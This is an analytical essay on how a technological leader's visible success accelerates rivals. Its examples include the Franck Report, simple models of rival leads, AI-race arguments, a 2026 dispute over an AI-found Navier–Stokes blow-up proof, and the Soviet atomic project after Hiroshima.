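# How a leader's visible success accelerates its rivals

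## The argument and its parts

When a country or company pulls ahead in a race for a new technology, and its rivals can see that it has succeeded, they may speed up. Rivals who doubted that the technology could work stop doubting, and those who had spent little on it find the money. The leader then keeps its advantage for less time than it would have if its success had gone unseen. Writers have applied this argument to nuclear weapons, to space flight and, in the last few years, to artificial intelligence. The argument always depends on an estimate of how much later the rival would have succeeded if it had not seen the leader's success.

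An early and unusually clear version of the argument dates from June 1945, five weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb. Seven scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the Manhattan Project, formed a committee on the bomb's political consequences. James Franck chaired the committee and Eugene Rabinowitch drafted its report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned that without an international agreement, the nuclear arms race would be on "in earnest not later than the morning after our first demonstration". The committee guessed that other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level with the United States if it kept working hard.

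The committee had little faith in secrecy. The basic facts of nuclear power were common knowledge, Russian physicists had understood their implications by 1940, and they could retrace the American steps within a few years despite any attempt at concealment. A demonstration would still matter, because a rival that has seen nothing must pay for huge and laborious plants "on the basis of guesswork", without knowing that the "thing does work", and the committee expected such a rival to enter the race only reluctantly. The United States could also use the extra time. It was starting a second stage of production, which would make explosive material from the common isotopes of uranium and thorium and yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. If there was no hope of a treaty, Franck and colleagues wanted to delay the race at least until that stage was complete.

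They saw that their own advice to wait could backfire. If the American public would not fund the work without a demonstration, enough information might leak out for the other nations to start their own work while the United States made no progress.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, as the Nuclear Museum recounts. The government's panel of scientific advisers disagreed with it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, because they thought no technical test would convince Japan to surrender. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which was considering how to use the bomb, sided with the panel. That decision was about Japan, a separate matter from the report's forecast about rivals, which the bombing of Hiroshima soon tested.

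### Premises and terms

Without the bomb, the argument runs like this:

1. A display of success raises a rival's belief that success is possible.
2. A display also raises the rival's will to pay for it.
3. Either change brings the rival's own success forward.
4. So the leader keeps less of its lead than it expected.

The *leader* is whoever first reaches a capability. A *rival* is anyone still working towards it, or able to start. The *lead* is the time between the leader's success and the rival's.

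Any of these steps can fail. The leader's success can't further convince a rival that is already certain. A rival that already spends all it can is unable to spend more, however motivated it becomes, and one that thinks it is hopelessly behind may lose its motivation. Extra money does little for a rival that lacks something it cannot buy quickly, such as uranium ore in 1945 or advanced chips now. The conclusion that the lead will be shorter than the leader expected also assumes that the leader did not foresee this effect. A leader that foresaw it, as Franck's committee did, would have planned on the shorter lead from the start.

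A *display* is any event by which a rival learns of the leader's success. It can affect the rival in several ways, which are easy to confuse. Suppose two bakers on the same street have both tried and failed to make a gluten-free croissant that flakes. One morning the first baker puts a tray of them in the window, and a queue forms. The tray, the queue and the gossip are all displays. In a technology race, a display might be a use, a test, a launch, a publication, an announcement or a credible rumour.

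The second baker now knows that such a croissant can exist. She has no recipe, but she can stop wondering whether the idea is hopeless. This is *proof of feasibility*. She also learns from the queue that people will pay for one, which is *proof of demand* and would be welcome even if she had known for years how to make them. Because she fears for her Saturday trade, she takes out a loan and starts working nights. This added will, money and urgency is the *spur*, which contains no information about pastry.

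Finally, she might buy a croissant, read the ingredients on the bag and cut the pastry open to look at the layers. That is a *leak of method*, meaning technical information about how the leader did it. A leak can come with the display or separately. If the first baker's apprentice had sold her the recipe a month earlier, she would have learned much less from the queue.

The first baker can protect his recipe to some extent by keeping the ingredients off the bag and paying his apprentice well, but he can't sell the croissant without revealing that it can be made.

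### How much of a lead survives

A little arithmetic shows how these effects combine. Say that when the leader succeeds, the rival has *W* months of work left at its present pace. If the rival sees nothing and carries on as before, the lead will be *W* months. Now suppose the display saves the rival a share *s* of that work, because it can skip dead ends or copy a method, and suppose its effort rises by a factor *k*, where *k* = 1 means no change. The work left shrinks to (1 − *s*)*W*, and the rival gets through it *k* times as fast. The time left is therefore

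(1 − *s*)*W* / *k*.

If a rival has 48 months of work left and the leader's display saves it a quarter of that (*s* = 0.25), 36 months of work remain. If the rival also works 1.5 times as fast (*k* = 1.5), it finishes in 24 months, so the leader has a lead of two years instead of the four it expected. The saved work alone would cut the lead to 36 months, and the extra effort alone would cut it to 32.

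Leaks of method act mostly through *s*, while the spur and proof of demand act mostly through *k*. Proof of feasibility acts through both, which is part of why people argue about it so much. Engineers spend less time asking whether to try, and a backer who had thought the project a fantasy becomes more willing to fund it. Because *k* measures pace rather than budget, a rival that doubles its spending may move only a little faster if the new staff need a year of training or the factory takes three years to build. *k* can also fall below 1. If the rival in the example loses heart and halves its effort, its time left grows to 72 months, and the display has lengthened the lead.

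The same calculation shows how much the leader gains by hiding its success. If it does so for *D* months, the rival works at its old pace for those months and only then benefits from seeing the success, so the lead comes to *D* + (1 − *s*)(*W* − *D*)/*k*. With the numbers above, hiding the success for a year extends the lead from 24 months to 30, or half a month for each month of silence, provided that nothing leaks. Franck and colleagues made roughly this case for postponement in words. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of competing AI firms, contains a similar mechanism. A firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a lag, and a longer lag lets the firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. This makes an agreement to go slowly more tempting to break.

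The argument is hard to apply to a real race because we can observe when the rival arrived but not *W*, the time it would have taken without the leader's display. A 24-month gap is equally consistent with a 48-month lead that the display cut in half and a 24-month lead that it did not affect.

### Why a shrinking lead matters

Losing a lead matters most to a leader that planned to use it, rather than one that only wanted to be first. In AI, the planned use is usually caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in June 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" parts of the lead to get safety right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the passage and finds it unclear how the plan would work. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the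 Claude models, put the American lead over China at several months at least. It raised the hope of locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and warned that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend.

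These plans are measured in months, so losing half the lead matters a great deal. At the values in the example, a projected lead of 24 months becomes 12, which just covers a year of extra care, and a projected lead of 12 months becomes 6, which does not. However, American companies release models all the time, so any lead measured today already reflects any effect of past displays. The formula applies to leads projected from a rival's undisturbed pace.

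A leader that slows or stops can lose ground even if its rivals aren't startled into working harder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, models a follower that moves at its own research pace, *a*, plus an extra amount proportional to the gap, *G*, with δ setting the strength of that extra pull. If the leader stops, the follower draws level in a time of (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*). Doubling the gap less than doubles this time, because a follower that is further behind also closes faster. If the leader only slows, the follower can never overtake it as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research pace, which is about 13% of the leader's full speed in the paper's worked case, though the lead can still shrink.

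A blunter objection to using a lead for safety is that the lead was never long enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. He also estimates that voluntary steps would gain little time. Anthropic had committed to try a 14-day wait before using a new model to help develop the next. He estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay two milestones in the automation of work by about two and four weeks, and that delaying one large training run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If he is right, whether a display halves the lead is a secondary concern for anyone hoping to use it for safety.

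### Who makes the argument about AI

The idea also appears in writing from the leading companies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leader can pull others towards better safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He treats this as a tension his company has to manage and says it has at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He does not say how large the acceleration is. Three other pieces make the argument much more forcefully, though not all in the same sense.

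In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen grants that the United States could well beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. But Gwern argues that the win would spur other countries to build it too, because they would know that AGI was possible, learn more and more about how to build it, and feel they had to hurry "before it's too late". Gwern thinks the winner would have a lead of a year or two at most, and asks supporters of the race what they would do with it.

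Gwern first made this argument in November 2024, in a comment on Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, in which the journalist Garrison Lovely attacked a congressional commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Relying on a travel report by the physicist Steve Hsu, Gwern described China as not racing and content to catch up later. That description was too simple. Larks (2024) reposted the comment in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, where a reader passed on a correction from Hsu that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier. A leader's success has less room to accelerate a rival that is already trying to keep up.

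In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that racing ahead in AI often speeds up competitors, because knowledge leaks through papers, freely released models and distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Their chief example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release itself confirmed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, which they attribute to industrial capacity and know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. The gap between o1 and R1 is also short enough to raise the question of how far along DeepSeek already was when o1 came out.

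Mateusz's forum post *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025), written at the research group Convergence Analysis, discusses the spur. He argues that an American project to gain a decisive advantage through AI may look like a good bet in isolation, but that rivals would react, as they did after Hiroshima and during the space race, leaving the United States only a short window in which to use any advantage it won. In this version of the argument, rivals can react before the leader has any visible success, because a declared bid for dominance is alarming enough. Rendall and colleagues similarly write that China does not yet appear bent on racing but may feel compelled to if talk of a race takes hold. Mateusz also records the usual reply that China would race whatever the United States did, which in the formula means that *k* would rise anyway.

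## What a rival learns from knowing that it can be done

Franck's committee expected a rival to hesitate over the cost of huge plants until it knew that a bomb would work. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener tried to estimate the value of that knowledge in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He wrote that the "largest single item of information which we can make public" about atomic explosives is that they exist. He argued that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer approaches it differently, and is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener concluded that the possibility of the bomb was the one secret the United States might have kept, and that the country had given it to every potential enemy.

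He compared the scientist to a codebreaker, for whom the most important thing to know is that the message is not gibberish. People who want to frustrate codebreakers sometimes mix meaningless messages in with the real ones. A codebreaker who suspects a message is meaningless will drop it after a few failures, while one who is sure it means something will try again.

Wiener gave no calculation for his fifty per cent. Setting *s* = 0.5 in the formula for the lead would cut a rival's remaining 48 months of work to 24, but the true figure must depend on the kind of work. Knowing that it can be done may spare someone looking for a proof years of doubt and false starts, but someone building a factory still has to build it. Wiener thought other countries would need "merely a few years" once they knew it could be done, because able scientists and good laboratories were so widespread.

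### When the news changes a decision

Suppose a project costs 30 and is worth 100 if it works. A rival that puts the chance of success at 20% expects to lose 10 (0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10), so it stays out. Then a leader succeeds in public. The rival now knows that the project is feasible, expects to gain 70, and starts work, although neither the cost nor the value of success has changed.

A rival that already put the chance of success at 90% expected to gain 60, so it started long ago. The leader's success raises its expected gain to 70 but doesn't change what the rival does.

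If an attempt costs 30 and the prize is 100, a rival expects to gain only if it puts its chance of success above 30%. A display of success brings in rivals by raising their estimates past that threshold, and a rival at 28% needs only a small increase. This assumes that coming second is still worth the cost. If the leader's success cuts the prize for everyone else to 25, even a rival that is certain of success expects to lose 5.

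Suppose a doubtful rival could settle the question itself with a feasibility study. The study is worth up to 14 to the rival at 20%, because it has a one-in-five chance of leading to a gain of 70. It is worth only 3 to the rival at 90%, because it has a one-in-ten chance of saving the 30. If the study costs 5, the doubtful rival should pay for it without waiting for the leader, whose demonstration would save it only the fee and a few months. But if the only real test is to build most of the thing, at a cost of 25, no rival at 20% will run it, and such a rival gets the answer only because the leader paid for the work.

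The news doesn't have to be certain to change a rival's decision. Suppose a rumour of success is three times as likely to spread if the project is feasible as if it isn't. A rival that hears it should raise its estimate of the chance that the project is feasible from 20% to 43%. The project is still more likely than not to fail, but the rival now expects to gain about 13 and should start.

### Learning how hard the problem is

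In many races, rivals are more uncertain about how hard the task is than about whether anyone can do it. The economist Jay Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modelled a two-stage race between firms that do not know their hazard rate, meaning the chance of success in any given period. When one firm completes the first stage, its rival falls behind but also learns that the work may be easier than it feared. Choi summarised this second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" and pointed out that existing models had ignored it.

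A simplified version with a single stage shows the size of the effect. Two laboratories face the same task. If the task is easy, each has a 0.5 chance of finishing it in any year, and if it is hard the chance is only 0.1. At the start both cases look equally likely, so the expected yearly chance is 0.30. Then the leader finishes within the first year. That was five times as likely to happen if the task is easy, so the rival should now put the probability of the easy case at 5/6. Its expected yearly chance rises to

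5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.43.

An easy task takes 2 years on average and a hard one takes 10, so the rival's expected wait falls from 6 years to about 3 years and 4 months.

The task is as hard as it was before, but the rival has corrected its estimate. If it would have carried on at the same pace anyway, it will finish no sooner. It gains time only if the better estimate persuades it to stay in the race, hire more people or spend more. In the formula for the lead, such news leaves *s* at zero and changes *k*. This effect is weaker than the one Wiener described, in which knowing that an answer exists already puts someone halfway to finding it.

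How long the leader took also matters. Suppose the rival learns that the leader needed five years. A laboratory would probably have finished well before then in the easy case, so the hard case is now about twice as likely as the easy one. The rival's expected yearly chance of success is now 0.23, lower than the 0.30 it assumed before it knew anything. A success can therefore prove that something is possible and still make it look harder. Rivals who hear only that the leader succeeded, and assume that it was quick, will be too optimistic.

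A long period without success has the opposite effect to a quick success. In the same example, if the leader hasn't succeeded after a year, the rival should lower the expected yearly chance to 0.24. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models this kind of discouragement. As time passes without a success, firms in the model grow more pessimistic, cut their research spending and may leave the race.

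An announcement of success is especially powerful when it comes late. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models a project whose first stage is either feasible or impossible. Suppose the odds start even, and a firm would need two years on average to complete the stage if it is feasible. After two years in which neither firm has announced anything, a firm that expects prompt announcements should put the chance of feasibility at only 12%. One disclosed success raises that to 100%, so a firm that was about to give up revises its estimate the most. In this model, however, a firm that announces its success also hands over the solution, so its rival learns more than that the stage is feasible.

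Choi's question, "why not me?", assumes that the two firms face the same difficulty. If the leader had better machines or a uniquely gifted team, the rival may not be able to do the same, and it should take less encouragement from the leader's success.

### What the news leaves out

A rival that hears only of a success doesn't know which route worked. Suppose there are four possible routes to a result, each taking a year to try. The rival starts with even odds that the result is feasible, and if it is, exactly one route works. Without any news, each failure makes it less likely that any route works. After two failures the rival should put the chance of feasibility at one in three, and after three at one in five. Its backers may well stop paying before it tries the fourth route.

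Now suppose the rival knows from the start that somebody has succeeded. After three failures, it can conclude that the fourth route works, so it has every reason to continue. This is probably the best argument for Wiener's remark about a changed attitude. But the search still takes two and a half years on average, compared with one year for a rival that also knows which route to take. Knowing only that somebody has succeeded therefore saves much less time than a full leak of the method would.

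The rival doesn't know the cost either. In the investment example, it assumed a cost of 30. If the leader actually spent 110 on a result worth 100, a rival that spends the same to copy it will lose 10, even though the project was certain to work.

A rival that doesn't know which of the four routes is right can try them all at once if it has enough people or machines. It spends four times as much per year but finishes in one year, just as it would have if it had known the right route from the start. For most of history, few researchers could do this. A company that can run thousands of copies of an AI model can do it, and one did in September 2026 after hearing a rumour.

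### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Under the official statement, a solver can prove any one of four versions, either that the flow always stays smooth (A and B) or that it can break down (C and D). Versions C and D allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

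OpenAI gives its account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August, with results in mathematics and elsewhere that it called unprecedented. After its staff heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, they decided to try the model on all the open ones and a few other problems. Copies of the model worked in groups as agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored version of the internet. OpenAI gave some groups versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem and gave others versions C and D, so it was trying both possible answers at once.

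OpenAI also gave the agents some problems that it expected to be easier. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a flow. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on it and proved that such a fluid can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI had not expected this. It moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. It also switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.

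On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of some 10,000 agents had a proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force and with finite energy, can blow up. This establishes versions C and D. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Euler proof had taken about 50 of the 88 hours, so the concentrated work on Navier–Stokes lasted at most about 38 hours.

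OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that the text the agents produced on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

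The rumour was false. It concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, who had worked together for most of a year using AI models from both companies. They made their breakthrough on 15 August. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations by 22 August.

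They had proved that three systems can blow up under a smooth outside force: the three-dimensional Euler equations, the Boussinesq equations for fluids of varying density, and the equations for a fluid seeping through a porous material. They also believed they had proved blow-up for an easier version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but had not finished checking the proof. None of these is a Millennium problem. In his blog post *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, the mathematician Terence Tao welcomed the work as a breakthrough but wrote that the pair "do not quite achieve these goals yet", referring to blow-up for Navier–Stokes itself.

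OpenAI nevertheless believed the rumour that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too. When it contacted them on 6 September, it offered to announce the two results together and to recognise their priority. Sébastien Bubeck, who spoke for OpenAI in these talks, says in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* that he was surprised to learn they had solved Euler instead. Nobody had been ahead of OpenAI on Navier–Stokes, and its effort to catch up had put it in the lead.

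There was some reason to believe the rumour. Alpöge had already used one of Anthropic's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another famous problem, as Smithsonian Magazine notes. Alpöge and Buckmaster, in turn, learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress, and they dropped their plan to spend longer on a readable write-up. They published just before midnight on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI, and Buckmaster described one of their own papers as "AI slop".

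### What explains the 88 hours

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the rumour started the effort. He wrote that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem, and that "we were curious if ours could do it too". This echoes Choi's "why not me?" Mathematicians already expected the Navier–Stokes question to have an answer one way or the other. The new information for OpenAI, if the rumour was true, was that AI models had become good enough to find it.

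Rivalry probably played a part too. Willison thinks OpenAI saw a chance to show off its new model. A rumour about an unknown academic might have had less effect, but this one gave OpenAI both the information and a motive to compete, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two.

The rumour explains why OpenAI tried that week, but it less easily explains the scale of the effort on Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI concentrated its agents there only after they had solved Euler. By then, its own success on a closely related problem was better evidence than any rumour. A few million dollars is also not much for a company of OpenAI's size, so it did not need to be very confident before trying.

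Willison compares the episode to computer security, where the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy had recently argued that anyone who hears a rumour of an unpatched bug can now set agents to look for it. Willison suggests the same may now be true in mathematics, with knowledge of an unpublished solution triggering millions of dollars of spending. If so, rivals who can set agents to search will find bare news more useful than they would have in Wiener's day. A rumour narrows their search from hundreds of well-known open problems to a handful.

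The new model's own ability is the most natural explanation for the success itself. Its agents solved the Euler problem with no outside force acting on the fluid, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet done. Two months later, *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) gave their own proof of a result of that kind. Bubeck says that nobody on OpenAI's team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so the team could not have contributed much of the mathematics.

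If this explanation is right, the model would have found the proof whenever OpenAI first set it to work on the problem. A company with a new model unusually good at mathematics would surely have tried it on famous open problems before long, so the rumour may have saved only weeks. But OpenAI did not try the new model without the rumour, or report what an older model could do with the rumour, so there is no comparison to show how much the rumour helped.

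Buckmaster, however, alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then adopted the same method to solve the full problem, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports. If he is right, the method itself leaked to OpenAI, so the episode is poor evidence that rivals benefit from knowing only that a problem can be solved.

Gossip might have carried the idea of using a smooth outside force along with the claim of success, or OpenAI might have seen the pair's work before they released it, which it denies. OpenAI's mistaken belief that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes fits that denial, since anyone with a good account of the method would probably have known that its result was for Euler. The evidence for the mistake is largely OpenAI's own word, although its first message to Alpöge offered the pair all the academic credit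 for Navier–Stokes.

The other possible channel is training data. Throughout the project, the pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, but it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. In a later post that eChai collected as *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), Buckmaster drew attention to the date OpenAI gave for the start of the model's training, 28 August, which was six days after Lean had confirmed the pair's Euler proof. The timing makes a leak possible, but it doesn't show that their drafts were in the training data, or that the model learned anything useful from them.

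The two sides also disagree about how similar the proofs are. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method. In its written account, OpenAI calls the proofs significantly different, and Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different.

Even a close resemblance would have an innocent explanation, because the general method was public. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing it, and by 2023 they had used it to make a version of the Euler equations blow up under a rough force. The method adds an endless series of ever-smaller layers of motion to a fluid. Each layer makes the next one grow, and infinitely many of these steps fit into a finite time. The remaining problem was to do this with a smooth force.

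In May 2026, four months before the rumour, *Finite-Time Blow-Up in an Elementary Model of the 3D Navier-Stokes Equations* (Palasek, 2026) achieved a blow-up with smooth forcing in a simplified model and discussed how to carry it over to the full equations. *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) lists OpenAI, Alpöge and Buckmaster together among those who have used the layered method. The official problem also includes versions with an outside force, which OpenAI had assigned to some of its agents from the start. The agents could have reached the forced route by reading the problem and the literature.

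A leak is possible, but OpenAI did not need one. TNW points out three facts that could settle the matter: which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether the company could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

Later work gives a rough idea of how close the field already was, and so of how much sooner the proof arrived because of the rumour. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), a simpler proof of OpenAI's result, reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a blow-up for Navier–Stokes with no outside force. It was published on 27 November, less than twelve weeks after OpenAI's announcement. This suggests that somebody would have solved the prize problem within months even if OpenAI had heard nothing on 1 September, although by the time Alpöge and Buckmaster finished, they too knew that it could be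 done.

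## Hiroshima and the Soviet bomb

OpenAI could act on a rumour within days because it already had the machines it needed. A country that wanted an atomic bomb in 1945 needed mines, reactors and chemical plants, and learning that a bomb worked did not provide them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. But the Soviet project had begun almost three years before Hiroshima, it had spies in the Manhattan Project, and within days of the bombing the US government published a book on how its scientists had done the work. To estimate how much the explosion itself sped up the Soviet bomb, one has to separate its effect from those of the early start, the spies and the book.

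### A small project before August 1945

Soviet physicists began studying nuclear fission soon after its discovery. In 1939 and 1940 Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich published papers on the conditions for a chain reaction. They also calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, but the war kept that paper from being published. The historian David Holloway describes this work in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). News from abroad was already having some effect. According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), Soviet researchers learned from a 1940 New York Times article how far the American and German programmes had come. That July, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a history based on Russian publications and documents, three senior academicians warned the government that Britain, the United States and Germany were working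 "feverishly" on the problem.

The German invasion of June 1941 stopped nearly all of this research. That October, a Soviet agent in London passed on the report of the MAUD Committee, a group of British physicists who had concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. (Enriched uranium contains more than the natural share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily.) The Soviet government did not act on the report. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected a trap.

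On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. A further decision in February 1943 led to the creation of Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. It grew slowly. By Shamberg's figures, it had 74 employees at the end of April 1944, 25 of them scientists. A year later the uranium mines of Soviet Central Asia had 565 workers, and donkeys and occasionally camels carried ore out of the Pamir Mountains.

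Beria took over the project from Vyacheslav Molotov in December 1944. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, takes this as a sign that Stalin was determined not to let the United States get too far ahead. Work sped up, but in May 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people for the laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole project had about 1,000 people early that year, or perhaps fewer.

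### Potsdam and the decree of 20 August

Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July, with an expected force of 5 kilotons. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was several times more powerful than expected. Eight days later, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman remembered Stalin answering that he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, remembered a "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod.

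Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam wrote in their memoirs that Stalin then talked of speeding up the Soviet project. A Russian historian also said he had overheard such an order, but a reviewer in The New York Review of Books gave his story little weight because his book contained many serious errors. Whatever Stalin said in July, the decree that transformed the programme came on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima.

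The State Defense Committee, the small wartime cabinet that Stalin chaired, issued the 13-point decree. The first point created a Special Committee of nine men with Beria as chairman. Two were scientists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. The others included Georgy Malenkov, one of the most powerful men in the Communist Party, and Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran the state planning agency, Gosplan. A Technical Council of eleven, most of them scientists, would examine research plans and designs before they reached the committee.

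The Special Committee was responsible for work ranging from research to the production of a bomb, and for uranium deposits in the Soviet Union and in "Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, and other countries." The Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) set up the First Main Directorate to run the laboratories and factories, and moved Boris Vannikov from his post as commissar for munitions to lead it. The Special Committee had ten days to propose which existing institutes, design offices and factories the Directorate should take over.

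The decree let the Special Committee decide how much money, labour and material the Directorate required, and Gosplan would enter the amounts in the plan under "special expenditures". The State Bank would finance the construction. The Directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities, and no outside organisation could interfere in its work or ask about it without special permission. The decree's last point put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence on the uranium industry and atomic bombs. The decree contains no budget and no deadline for a bomb, so the growth of the workforce measures the change better than any sum of money.

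### Four years of construction

According to Holloway, Stalin told Kurchatov on 25 January 1946 to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. Radchenko stresses another part of the conversation, in which Stalin wanted the work done quickly and crudely and saw no need for a distinctively Russian route to the bomb. In April the government founded a secret weapons laboratory at Sarov, about 400 kilometres from Moscow, with Khariton as chief designer. A June decree gave the laboratory until 1 September 1947 to build experimental bombs.

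Kurchatov started his first reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946, with about 45 tons of uranium and 400 tons of graphite. It was a research reactor, and plutonium for a bomb had to come from a much larger one in the Urals. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, were building that reactor and its chemical plants in 1947 and 1948. The reactor reached full power in June 1948, broke down repeatedly and had to close for major repairs between January and March 1949. The first piece of plutonium metal, weighing 8.7 grams, was ready on 14 April. The plant finished the bomb's two plutonium hemispheres at the beginning of August, and the bomb exploded at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, later that month.

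According to official figures cited by Holloway, more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way in 1951. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, chiefly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and plutonium production. These totals come from two years after the first test, so they overstate what the first bomb required. But the Central Asian uranium enterprise alone had more than 18,000 employees by the start of 1950, compared with 565 workers in the region's mines in April 1945.

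### What Stalin wanted

Stalin spent heavily on a bomb even though the Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that Stalin saw the bombing as aimed at the Soviet Union. Stalin believed Japan was about to lose anyway, so he thought the United States had used the bomb to limit Soviet gains in the Far East and make Moscow more pliable over Europe. He responded by refusing to make concessions and by building his own bomb as fast as possible.

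Shamberg quotes the memoirs of Colonel B. N. Chirkov, who ran the Central Asian mines and recalled Stalin's reasoning. Stalin believed the Americans had only a few bombs and would need about five years to equip their air force with them, after which they would want to dictate terms. The Soviet Union had to have its own bomb by then. Kurchatov had assured the leadership that this was realistic if he could get the uranium.

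Radchenko argues instead that Stalin wanted the bomb as the mark of a great power and doubted its military value. In November 1945 Stalin told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka that armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars. This disagreement matters for the history of the Cold War, but much less for the speed of the Soviet project, because a desire for status can lead a dictator to fund a bomb as readily as fear can.

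It is harder to say whether Stalin would have done the same without Hiroshima. He already knew a great deal about the American project, and Holloway thinks he would have wanted his own bomb even if Truman had told him candidly about the American one. The war with Japan also ended in the two weeks between the bombing and the decree, which freed workers and factories for other uses. Vannikov, for example, was needed less urgently in munitions.

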